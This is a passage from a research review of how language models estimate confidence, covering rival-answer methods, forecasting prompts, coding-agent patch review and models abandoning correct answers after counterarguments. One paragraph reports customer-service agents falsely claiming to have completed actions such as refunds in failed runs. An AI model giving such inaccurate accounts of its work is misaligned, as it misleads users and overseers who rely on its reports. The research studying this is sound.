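| Model | Stated confidence | Divided by the total | DINCO (averaged with agreement) | Agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.310, 0.791 | 0.232, 0.870 | 0.117, 0.857 | 0.236, 0.785 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.364, 0.697 | 0.069, 0.812 | 0.170, 0.825 | 0.233, 0.780 |
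| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.226, 0.773 | 0.183, 0.825 | 0.037, 0.857 | 0.065, 0.808 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.311, 0.731 | 0.267, 0.787 | 0.101, 0.791 | 0.303, 0.713 |

Dividing by the total raised AUROC by between 0.05 and 0.12 for all four models. Recalibration could not have produced this gain, so the ratings of rival answers added information. This is clearer evidence of a differential shift than any experiment with written objections provides.

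Some of the gain comes from breaking ties. Measuring Qwen3-8B's confidence as the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct left a third of all pairs of answers exactly tied. With DINCO, only 0.2% were tied. Breaking ties at random would not raise AUROC, but DINCO tended to rank right answers above wrong ones, even among answers that had all started with a confidence of 1.

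The best competing method used the probability that the model would produce its exact answer. Compared with this method, DINCO lowered ECE by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on SimpleQA (with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Compared with plain stated confidence, the reduction on TriviaQA was 0.196. But for Qwen3-1.7B, the answer's probability had a lower ECE than DINCO in the main version of the test (0.104 versus 0.177). It also had a slightly higher AUROC than DINCO on SimpleQA for both closed models.

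Rating the rivals separately seems to matter. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tried the 2023 prompt with ten guesses in one reply, and Qwen3-8B's AUROC was only 0.604. For three of the four models in the table, this prompt did worse than asking for the confidence in one answer.

Extra computation does not explain the result either. DINCO used five repeated answers and five rivals, which Wang and Stengel-Eskin count as ten calls. It needed 32% more computation than agreement over ten repeated answers, because the model also has to rate each rival. Raising the number of repeated answers to 100 used 7.6 times as much computation as DINCO and hardly improved agreement, which remained less well calibrated than DINCO. More repeats measure more precisely how often the model gives an answer, but they don't show whether it would also accept a different one.

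The results are weaker for the many users who see only a closed model's text. When DINCO used stated numbers and a list of rivals instead of token probabilities, its AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.697 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.750 and 0.748 for agreement alone. DINCO still had better ECE than agreement (0.161 against 0.220 for GPT-4.1 and 0.079 against 0.170 for Gemini), but recalibration can also improve ECE. The question about the Mufti suggests one reason for the weaker AUROC. If a model states 100% confidence in nearly every answer it is asked about, the total of its stated confidences mostly reflects the number of rivals rather than which questions it can answer.

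An independent comparison supports the general approach but does not show that DINCO is the best version of it. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 24 methods that need only a model's text output, using four models and four sets of questions. Methods that compare candidate answers generally did well, especially when the options were known in advance. Methods that combine several signals also generally did well, but no method was best in every setting.

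### When researchers supply the wrong answers

The rival answers in these experiments come from the model or from the options in the question. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, had GPT-4o-mini write three plausible wrong answers to each question, then showed nine models these answers mixed with the right one. The prompt guaranteed that one of the four was correct. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037, a much larger improvement than any in the tables above.

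But showing the right answer also makes the question easier. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73%. If nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence fell only from about 80% to 77%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 8% to 47%, and the same calculation gives an average confidence of about 83% before and 79% after. On these estimates, the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed mainly because accuracy rose.

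On TriviaQA, the options raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 90% to 95.5% and its ECE from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara suggests that familiar options inflate confidence on easy questions. That can't be the main explanation, because overconfidence can contribute at most 0.045 to the ECE of a model that is right on 95.5% of questions. The rest must come from answers on which GPT-4o was underconfident.

The experiment is a fair test for systems that choose from a list containing the right answer. It doesn't show what a model gains from generating rival answers itself, since those answers may all be wrong. Wang and Zhang describe a prompt that deals with this by adding "none of the above" to the model's own guesses and requiring the probabilities to add up to 1.

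### Errors that rivals do not expose

DINCO can't lower confidence in a wrong answer much if the model rates every rival as implausible. Qwen3-8B gave "a pair of binoculars" 0.01 and "a jar of honey" 0.12 as contents of the cello case. If those had been the only rivals, the total would have been 1.13 and confidence in the original answer would still have been 0.88. Wang and Stengel-Eskin reply that a rival only has to seem plausible to the model being tested, not to an expert, and that the models gave the rivals they generated high ratings on average. A rival can even be the right answer, as long as it contradicts the original one.

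The number of rivals also affects the model's confidence. If a model gives 0.6 to any year of birth it is shown, five rivals reduce its confidence to 0.17 and twenty reduce it to 0.05, although it has the same information in both cases. Part of the result depends on how many rivals the researcher asked for, as it does with a list of objections. Using the same number for every question makes the confidences easier to compare, but questions differ in how many plausible answers they have.

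Rival answers can reveal that a model is guessing, but not that it has learned something false, because a model with a firm misconception rejects the rivals for the same reason it would if its answer were right. Suppose it assigns 0.95 to a wrong answer and 0.02 and 0.03 to two rivals. These add up to 1, so dividing by the total leaves its confidence at 0.95. If the model also repeats the wrong answer every time, agreement is 1, and averaging the two scores raises its confidence to 0.975.

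## Forecasts made after arguing for and against

A model may answer a trivia question correctly because it has memorised the answer. Forecasting questions avoid this problem if they ask about events after the model's training data ends and the model sees no later news. A researcher asks for the probability that an event will happen and later compares it with the outcome.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that a model told to ignore everything after a certain date can stop mentioning later events while its forecasts still reflect information about them.

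A forecast gives the probability of an event, which converts easily into confidence that an answer is right. A forecast of 30% is equivalent to answering "no" with 70% confidence, and the Brier score (lower is better) is the same either way. Losing confidence in a forecast means moving it towards 50%. A reason why an event may not happen is therefore an objection to a forecast of 80% but supports a forecast of 20%.

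### Thirty-seven prompts against a plain one

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, ran the largest test of prompts that ask for opposing reasons. They gave 100 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B, all since superseded. The questions covered subjects such as elections, wars, interest rates and the weather, and resolved in December 2024, at least four months after every model's training data ended. The plain prompt asked only for a probability, and each of the 37 other prompts added or changed one thing.

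In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. The version in this study adds a success story. The model writes as if a year has passed and the event "has definitely occurred", and describes what led to it. It then does the same for a world where the event has not occurred, and gives its forecast. Because the model gives no forecast before writing the two stories, the study compares one prompt with another and doesn't measure how a model's confidence changes after objections.

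The table shows this prompt and seven others that ask for opposing reasons, criticism or caution. The intervals follow from the published estimates and test statistics, which imply a standard error of about 0.0055 for each prompt. The last column gives the average distance of the forecasts from 50%, which was 13.4 points with the plain prompt.

| What the prompt added | Change in Brier score | 95% interval | Distance from 50% (points) |
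|---|---|---|---|
| List reasons why the event is likely and unlikely | −0.009 | −0.020 to 0.002 | 15.2 |
| Premortem | −0.008 | −0.019 to 0.003 | 15.4 |
| Imagine scenarios in which it does or does not happen | −0.007 | −0.018 to 0.004 | 14.7 |
| Review the reasoning for errors and correct it | −0.004 | −0.015 to 0.007 | 16.5 |
| Simulate a debate in three turns | −0.003 | −0.014 to 0.008 | 13.9 |
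| Be cautious of overconfidence | 0.000 | −0.011 to 0.011 | 13.7 |
| Simulate a dialogue between a believer and a doubter | +0.009 | −0.002 to 0.020 | 13.9 |
| Write five candidate answers, weigh them and pick one | +0.033 | 0.022 to 0.044 | 17.5 |

Only the last prompt had a clear effect, and it made forecasts worse. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that models struggle to propose and judge competing predictions in one reply. Another possible reason is that picking one candidate discards the uncertainty expressed in the other four.

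The premortem's improvement has a p-value of 0.14 taken alone. With 37 prompts, a couple would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. This raises the premortem's p-value to 0.40. (The published table also gives 0.774, apparently because the correction ran twice.) In a simpler analysis that treats every forecast as independent, the premortem's improvement is 0.013, with a p-value of 0.019 before correction and 0.089 after. But four models forecasting the same event tend to be right or wrong together, so this analysis overstates the evidence. Even in this analysis, the three prompts that stayed significantly better after correction asked for base rates, frequencies or a general principle, not for opposing reasons.

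The study can't rule out a small benefit from the premortem. With a standard error of 0.0055, it would miss a true improvement of 0.01 more than half the time. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a calibrator trained on past outcomes and human forecasts lowered Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125. That improvement is more than twice the best estimate for the premortem and required no objections, though the two are only roughly comparable because the questions were different.

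The premortem moved the models' forecasts slightly further from 50%, and reviewing their own reasoning moved them further still. This is more surprising than the scores, because the forecasts would have moved towards 50% if writing a failure story made models generally cautious. The warning about overconfidence changed almost nothing, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that mild wording hardly lowers stated confidence. Most forecasts were already close to 50%, so these models had less room to lower their confidence than models that state 95% on trivia.

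In a second study with the same questions, Schoenegger and colleagues added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and tested longer prompts. One of these comes closest to having a model object to its answer and rate it again. It has the model list reasons for "no" and for "yes", rate their strength, state an initial probability, consider whether that number is too confident or not confident enough, and give a final one. Its Brier score was 0.004 worse than the plain prompt's, with an interval from −0.007 to 0.015. Combining the premortem with the imagined scenarios also made the score 0.004 worse, although each had seemed slightly helpful alone, which suggests the earlier gains were mostly noise.

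Results on newer models are similar, though the prompts only resemble objections. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) had models including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 predict the results of economics studies. Neither a prompt to consider a mixture of scenarios nor one to start from similar past studies systematically improved accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) used an algorithm to refine the prompt, which barely changed performance.

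### When most events do not happen

An earlier study, *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024), shows how a prompt can change a forecasting score without changing the information available to the model. The study tested PaLM 2, a Google model whose training data ended in July 2022, on 78 events from a prediction market in which Google employees bet a virtual currency. It compared the model's forecasts with the market's prices on 1 August 2022.

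In the "Both Sides" method, one prompt asks for all the evidence that the event will happen and another for all the evidence that it won't. A final prompt shows the model both arguments, tells it that it is a skilled forecaster and asks for a probability. The table gives Brier scores. The weighted score gives events that happened and events that didn't equal weight as groups, however many there were of each.

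| Forecaster | All events | Events that happened | Events that did not | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' market | 0.133 | 0.259 | 0.090 | 0.175 |
| Plain prompt | 0.122 | 0.341 | 0.050 | 0.196 |
| Skilled-forecaster prompt | 0.148 | 0.333 | 0.086 | 0.210 |
| Both Sides | 0.155 | 0.341 | 0.091 | 0.216 |

The plain prompt beat all the more elaborate methods and the market. But only about a quarter of the events happened, and PaLM 2 tended to give low probabilities to whatever it was asked about. When the researchers reworded each event as its opposite, the average probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to about 86% instead of 100%. Asking the model for a rationale before its forecast raised its probabilities, which hurt its score because most events didn't happen.

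Pratt and colleagues conclude that forecasting strategies hurt the score by raising probabilities, not by making the model worse at forecasting. This can't fully explain the result for Both Sides, because a general rise would have improved the score on events that happened, and that score stayed at 0.341. Most of the worsening comes from the skilled-forecaster prompt, which already includes an instruction to give reasons for and against. Adding the two written arguments made the score slightly worse again, both for events that happened and for those that didn't.

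The effect of a uniform shift is easy to calculate. Let m be the average forecast, y the share of events that happen, and d the amount subtracted from every forecast:

change in Brier score = d² − 2d(m − y)

Suppose a model gives a 40% chance to each of 100 events and 25 of them happen, for a Brier score of 0.21. If writing failure stories lowers every forecast to 25%, the score improves to 0.1875. This improvement is nearly three times the gain from the premortem, although the model still gives the same forecast to events that happen and events that don't. If 60 of the events had happened, the same shift would have worsened the score from 0.28 to 0.3625.

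A prompt that asks only why an event might not happen could look skilful on most forecasting tests just by lowering forecasts, since questions about dramatic change usually resolve to "no". The two prompts with the best scores in the 2025 study, which asked about frequencies and base rates, also had the lowest average forecasts, just under 43% compared with 45.3% for the plain prompt. Part of their apparent gain may come from this shift towards "no". The premortem raised the average slightly, to 46.9%, so the same shift doesn't explain its result.

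The weighted score is only a partial remedy. A forecaster who knows only that a quarter of events happen, and says 25% every time, gets a weighted score of 0.3125, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. The weighting therefore penalises a correct belief about how often events happen. A better check is to reword half of the questions, chosen at random, as their opposites. A drift towards "no" then helps on some questions and hurts on others, so any remaining gain must have another cause.

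In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026), a simulated portfolio became less volatile after a round of critique and revision, partly because the models held more cash, but returns tended to fall. Someone who looked only at volatility could mistake that caution for better judgement.

### Whether a model can name what would change its forecast

An objection can improve a forecast only if the forecast depends on the issue it raises. Suppose a model gives an airline a 10% chance of bankruptcy. This combines a 20% chance that the airline runs short of cash with a bankruptcy probability of 30% if it does and 5% if it doesn't (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10). Learning whether the airline will run short of cash would move the forecast to 30% or 5%. But if the forecast would be 10% whether or not demand for flights is weak, an objection about weak demand should not change it, however sensible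 the objection sounds.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can name the considerations that matter before they make a forecast. It defines a crux as a factual question on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. Small GPT-5-series models made all the forecasts before the events resolved. They forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times using prepared scouting reports, and each of 15 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, about 30 times using web searches.

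The researchers made two lists of cruxes for each event. For the first, a model predicted the cruxes without seeing any forecast. For the second, a model read the forecasts in pairs and extracted the factual questions on which they differed. The researchers then took up to 25 cruxes from each list and grouped those that asked about the same fact. They measured overlap as the share of groups containing cruxes from both lists. As a baseline, they shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from and measured the overlap again.

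For the basketball games, the overlap was 13.4%, compared with 39.2% after shuffling. For the Metaculus events, it was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% after shuffling. Before one game, the model predicted that free-throw shooting might be decisive, but its forecasts differed over facts such as how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier match. Asking for more specific cruxes did not raise the overlap.

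A score can fall below the baseline even if the model did no worse than guessing. The shuffled baseline measures how much two samples from one mixed list would overlap, so any consistent difference in subject or style between the lists lowers the real figure. On Metaculus, the model predicting the cruxes also hadn't seen the search results that the forecasts used. The basketball test is fairer because the model read every scouting report.

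Cruxes extracted from a single finished forecast came much closer to the baseline, with an overlap of 18.8% compared with 25.1% for basketball, and 48.5% compared with 44.0% on Metaculus. This is some reason to ask a model for objections after it has written out its reasoning instead of before.

Reber and colleagues used eleven prompts to have the model predict the Metaculus cruxes. In one, a premortem, they told the model that the consensus forecast had turned out "badly wrong", first by being too high and then too low, and asked which facts would explain each failure. Other prompts used a devil's advocate or a scripted debate. The researchers pooled the cruxes from all eleven prompts, so the premortem has no separate score. The pooled result shows only that including such prompts was not enough to close the gap.

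The study also counts every crux equally, whether settling it would move the forecast by one point or thirty. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), which Reber and colleagues describe, measures the effect of settling a crux more directly. Eight models each named one question that would be settled within 30 days and would bear on a prediction market, and the score depended on how far the market moved around the time the question was settled. The best model scored 0.016 bits of information, compared with 0.007 for picking a moment at random and 0.129 for picking the best moment with hindsight.

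A false belief that all 30 forecasts share isn't a crux by this definition. An objection to that belief would match nothing on the second list, even though it could be the most useful objection available.

An unsound objection can also move a forecast. The system that produced the Metaculus forecasts combines three estimates, one of them deliberately contrarian, and then has a model challenge the result. In the one example that Reber and colleagues print at length, from 1 March 2026, the question was whether Frontier Airlines' parent company would file for bankruptcy before 1 May. After the challenge, the system lowered the combined estimate from 16% to 10%. One of the two reasons it gave, that the company had not filed for bankruptcy as of 1 May, assumed the answer to the question, since that date was still two months away.

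## Coding agents that look for faults in their own work

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code to produce a patch, a set of changes meant to fix a problem in a software project. Hidden tests then show whether the patch works, so researchers can grade even hours of programming as right or wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary review of such patches with one that tells the reviewer to find bugs first. It also tests whether looking for bugs lowers confidence more on bad patches than on good ones, which most of the experiments described so far did not test.

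The study used 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded, wrote the patches. A separate session of the same model then read the task, the patch and the surrounding code, and stated a probability that the patch was correct. That session could explore the project but not run the tests.

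### Ordinary review and bug-finding

The ordinary prompt asks the reviewer to look at the patch and estimate whether it is correct. The bug-finding prompt tells the reviewer to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, and to give the probability that the patch is correct only after reporting them. Brackets in the table give 95% intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
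|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average confidence, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average confidence, bug-finding | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| ECE, ordinary → bug-finding | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.37 → 0.24 |
| Brier score, ordinary → bug-finding | 0.40 → 0.31 | 0.65 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.26 |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) |
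| AUROC, bug-finding | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

Bug-finding improved calibration for all three models. The share of failing patches that reviewers rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%, but confidence was still 20 to 40 points too high. A reviewer that ignored the patch and always stated the model's overall success rate would have had Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, better than any of the bug-finding reviews.

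Favouritism towards the model's own work doesn't seem to explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, both GPT and Gemini were more confident in GPT's patches. GPT gave its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's 91% and its own 72%. GPT's patches also passed more often in the main experiment, so both models may have rated them higher because they were better.

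### Did confidence fall more on failing patches?

For each patch, Kaddour and colleagues calculated how much lower confidence was after bug-finding than after ordinary review. They averaged these differences separately for patches that passed and patches that failed.

| Model | Fall on passing patches | Fall on failing patches | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
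| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Bug-finding shifted GPT's confidence by nearly the same amount across patches. Recalibrating its ordinary reviews with Platt scaling reduced their ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-finding. ECE should be higher than 0.01 on new tasks, since chance alone would produce about 0.04 on 100 patches. The comparison is also uneven because it recalibrates only the ordinary reviews. But bug-finding didn't improve GPT's AUROC, so recalibrating the bug-finding reviews too would give them no advantage.

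For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failing patches than on passing ones, and AUROC rose. Both groups of patches had started at almost the same confidence, so recalibration could not have made confidence fall more on one than on the other. If the differences are real, looking for bugs gave these two models new information.

That information may not have come from the bugs the reviewers found. Gemini's ordinary ratings clustered near 100%, and telling a model to be cautious can separate such similar ratings without any search for flaws, as it did when GPT-3.5 counted objects. Bug-finding reviewers also did more work, averaging 23.4 steps and $0.52 per patch, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for an ordinary review. The experiment had no group told only to be cautious, or only to review for longer.

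A sample of 100 tasks is enough to establish the overconfidence, because the success rates are uncertain by about ten points either way and the gaps are 34 points or more. It is too small to show whether bug-finding improves discrimination, since only 22 of Gemini's patches and 27 of Claude's passed, and Claude's interval for AUROC ranges from almost chance to fairly useful. If the true differences are as large as those in the table, an experiment would need about 270 tasks for Claude and 440 for Gemini to have an 80% chance of detecting them.

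Kaddour and colleagues also argue that bug-finding breaks a false consensus among the models. When the models rated their chances before starting, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those predictions were right. When they looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those predictions were right. Lower confidence alone could produce much of this improvement, because most patches failed, so a reviewer that predicts failure more often will be right more often.

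### Two patches that failed

One bug-finding reviewer raised an objection that could hardly apply to a correct patch. The task was to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, return a new identifier for some books. The patch added the identifier to the list of fields the site fetches. The ordinary reviewer noted that other identifiers worked the same way and gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further and saw that the function building the final output would omit the new field. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch did fail.

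In the other case, the patch added a missing method and also failed. The ordinary reviewer gave it 92%. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 85%, reporting only "minor concerns" that did not affect the main use.

These models' patches passed between 22% and 35% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the second reviewer's 85% confidence would be justified only if a search turned up nothing serious 10 to 20 times as often on good patches as on bad ones. Reviewers with AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.64 are unlikely to search that well.

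### Doubt before and during the work

Agents that reviewed a patch were not clearly better at predicting success than agents that had seen only the task and the project. When each model estimated its chance of success before starting work, AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. Each score was slightly higher than after ordinary review, but the differences were well within what chance could produce. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is.

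Combining GPT's ratings from before the work and after ordinary review shows that better discrimination can accompany worse calibration. Taking the lower of the two ratings gave an ECE of 0.32, almost as good as bug-finding, without any search for bugs. Taking the higher one gave the best AUROC in the study, 0.68, but an ECE of 0.44.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked agents for ratings a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through their work. Confidence usually fell, but about equally on runs that would succeed and runs that would fail. Claude's average went from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its true success rate of 27%. Its ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.21, but its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. If anything, its confidence fell more on successful runs (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points), so stopping Claude's runs whenever it lost confidence would have ended some that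 were going to succeed. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but it had only 22 successes, so the rise could be due to chance.

### Agents that state their concerns at every step

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), GPT-5.1 and four open models shopped in a simulated store, did household tasks in a text-based simulation and used copies of real websites. At each step the agent chose an action, rated its confidence in it, and then explained its concerns, what information might be missing and which alternatives it had considered. Because the rating came before the explanation, the concerns could affect only later ratings.

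One version removed these ratings and explanations from the agent's history, and another kept them. Letting the agent reread its earlier doubts did not reliably help. On the household tasks, keeping them lowered the AUROC of the final rating for four of the five models, with the largest drop for Qwen3.5-35B, from 0.899 to 0.536. For GPT-5.1, the AUROC rose from 0.849 to 0.949. Each figure comes from about 100 tasks.

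GPT-5.1 was overconfident in every version and on every set of tasks, with ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. Matsnev concludes that stated confidence is useful for ranking runs but needs recalibration before anyone treats it as a probability. Even the ranking is less impressive than it looks, because failing agents tend to take more steps. On the household tasks, a score based only on the number of steps had an AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.849 for GPT-5.1's final rating in the version without remembered doubts. On the shopping tasks, stated confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.861 against 0.735 for the number of steps.

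Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* for four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence late in the run, when an agent would be deciding whether its work was finished.

A high AUROC can also come from recognising easy tasks rather than good work. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measures the two abilities separately for small Qwen 2.5 agents in the same household simulation. Their confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88 for telling easier tasks from harder ones, but only about 0.65 for telling successful attempts at a task from failed ones. Someone deciding whether to accept a particular patch needs a confidence score that can do the latter.

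Asking agents for doubts may also make their work slightly worse. Averaged over all models and tasks, Matsnev's agents succeeded 28.6% of the time when earlier doubts were dropped, 27.8% when they were kept, and 27.0% when the agent also had to rate how clearly the user had stated the request. These differences are small enough to be chance, but a possible cause, seen in the transcripts, is that some agents wrote at length about whether the request was ambiguous and gave little thought to the next action.

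An agent's account of its work can also mislead a reviewer. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied customer-service agents, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In airline and retail tasks, nearly half of the failed runs ended with the agent claiming to have done something it had not, such as issuing a refund. Five older models judged these runs under several prompts, including one with a checklist of things to verify, and none got an AUROC above 0.65. Judges rated runs as more likely to be complete when the agent used words like "successfully", whether or not it had completed the task. But removing the final message did not get any judge above 0.65 either, so confident wording can't be the only reason they did poorly.

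In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent reviewed data analyses and estimated how often repeating each one would give a higher result. Its estimates correlated only weakly with the true rate (0.34), and even more weakly when the data contained no real effect (0.18).

### Splitting success into smaller claims

Reviewer models from the second half of 2026 are still overconfident when they give a single rating. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Qwen-3.8 27B rate completed runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. Their alternative to a single rating splits "the agent succeeded" into claims that must all be true, such as that the bug is gone and that nothing else broke. The reviewer lists evidence for and against each claim, notes what nobody checked, and rates each claim in a separate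 prompt. The final confidence is the product of these ratings. Each cell below gives ECE, then AUROC.

| Tasks (success rate) | GPT-5.6 Sol, one rating | GPT-5.6 Sol, split | Qwen, one rating | Qwen, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (73%) | 0.20, 0.57 | 0.16, 0.62 | 0.18, 0.66 | 0.09, 0.57 |
| Office systems (39%) | 0.58, 0.50 | 0.24, 0.67 | 0.49, 0.60 | 0.13, 0.62 |
| Long tasks with written skills (49%) | 0.46, 0.54 | 0.22, 0.65 | 0.41, 0.65 | 0.11, 0.65 |

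Splitting greatly improved calibration on two of the three sets of tasks, but part of the improvement comes from arithmetic. If five claims are each rated at 95%, their ratings multiply to 77%, and ten such ratings multiply to 60%, whether or not the reviewer has found a fault. AUROC better indicates what the reviewer learned. It rose on all three sets for GPT-5.6 Sol, but for Qwen it fell on programming and hardly changed on the other two sets.

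King and colleagues also gave Qwen the finished list of claims and evidence and asked for one overall rating. The evidence against success barely changed that rating, and ECE was 0.35, close to the 0.38 without the list. Rating the claims separately and multiplying the ratings gave an ECE of 0.10.

### Newer reviewers that can run code

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three Claude 5.5 models as code reviewers in November 2026. The models reviewed 90 patches that other agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites, and gave only a pass or fail verdict on each. All the patches had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Unlike the reviewers in the February study, these could run code and write their own tests. The table treats the verdict as a confidence signal with two levels. As before,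 a and b are the shares of right and wrong patches that the reviewer accepts.

| Reviewer and effort setting | Right patches accepted (a) | Wrong patches accepted (b) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

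With more effort, Opus rejected 12 more wrong patches without rejecting any more right ones. If it had only become more suspicious, it would have rejected more right patches too, so it seems to have become better at telling the two apart. The main comparison was preregistered. The grading is the weak point, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. Without those patches, the improvement for Opus is no longer statistically significant.

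Across all settings, reviewers accepted a wrong patch 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, they described the defect that made the patch wrong, and in only 106 did they raise no concern. Reviewers often noticed a fault but did not think it mattered enough to reject the patch, which may have been a fair judgement where the request did not cover that fault.

The reviewers raised no concerns in 106 of 495 reviews of wrong patches (21%), but they accepted the patch in 59%. A review that raises no concerns might therefore be much better evidence that a patch is correct than a verdict of acceptance is. That depends on how often correct patches also get reviews with no concerns, which Shen and colleagues did not count.

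Other reviewers are too strict. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models on code that describes computer hardware and found that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. Having the models reason before giving a verdict, instead of after, removed many of these false rejections. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code more. Telling overly strict reviewers to look for flaws would therefore be a poor way to correct them.

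Self-criticism also takes computing time that could be used in other ways. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model audit its own patches repeatedly on 500 programming tasks. Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. The model solved 36.8% of the tasks with auditing and 37.8% with a single attempt, and auditing took more than four times as many steps.

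In a check that worked better, the agent wrote a test for the bug and ran it on both the original and the patched code. A test that passed on both earned no credit, because passing it was no evidence that the patch had fixed anything. Mohsin and colleagues combined this check with a search over several places and ways to make the repair. The combination solved 52.8% of the tasks in about half as many steps as eight ordinary attempts, which solved 46.8%.

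## Experiments that show a model an argument against its answer

A model that criticises its own answer has to write objections and then decide how much weight to give them. If its confidence is no more accurate afterwards, either step could be the cause. Researchers can separate the two by controlling the objection and measuring only how the model reacts.

### Arguments for wrong answers, written to order

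Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tested how models react to objections that are certain to be wrong. They used 2,052 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. In one session, they instructed a model to defend a wrong option in exactly one, three, five or ten sentences, attacking every other option and avoiding hedging words such as "however" and "but". In a fresh session, the same model answered the question normally. If it was right, it then saw the argument for the wrong option and answered again.

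The table shows how often models abandoned a right answer. The last column covers trials that included a note to the model that it had produced the argument in an earlier session.

| Model | One sentence | Ten sentences | Average, all lengths | Average, labelled its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 96.8% | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.6% | 79.3% | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 61.4% | 71.9% | 64.3% | 83.0% |
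| Qwen3.5 9B | 36.3% | 45.8% | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.1% | 21.3% | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.4% | 20.7% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 19.1% | 15.7% | 17.5% | 20.3% |
| Average | 48.4% | 50.2% | 48.7% | 55.7% |

The length of the argument made almost no difference on average. The two smaller Qwen models changed their answers about ten percentage points more often after a ten-sentence argument than after a one-sentence argument. The three most stable models changed theirs slightly less often after the longer argument, but those differences could be due to chance.

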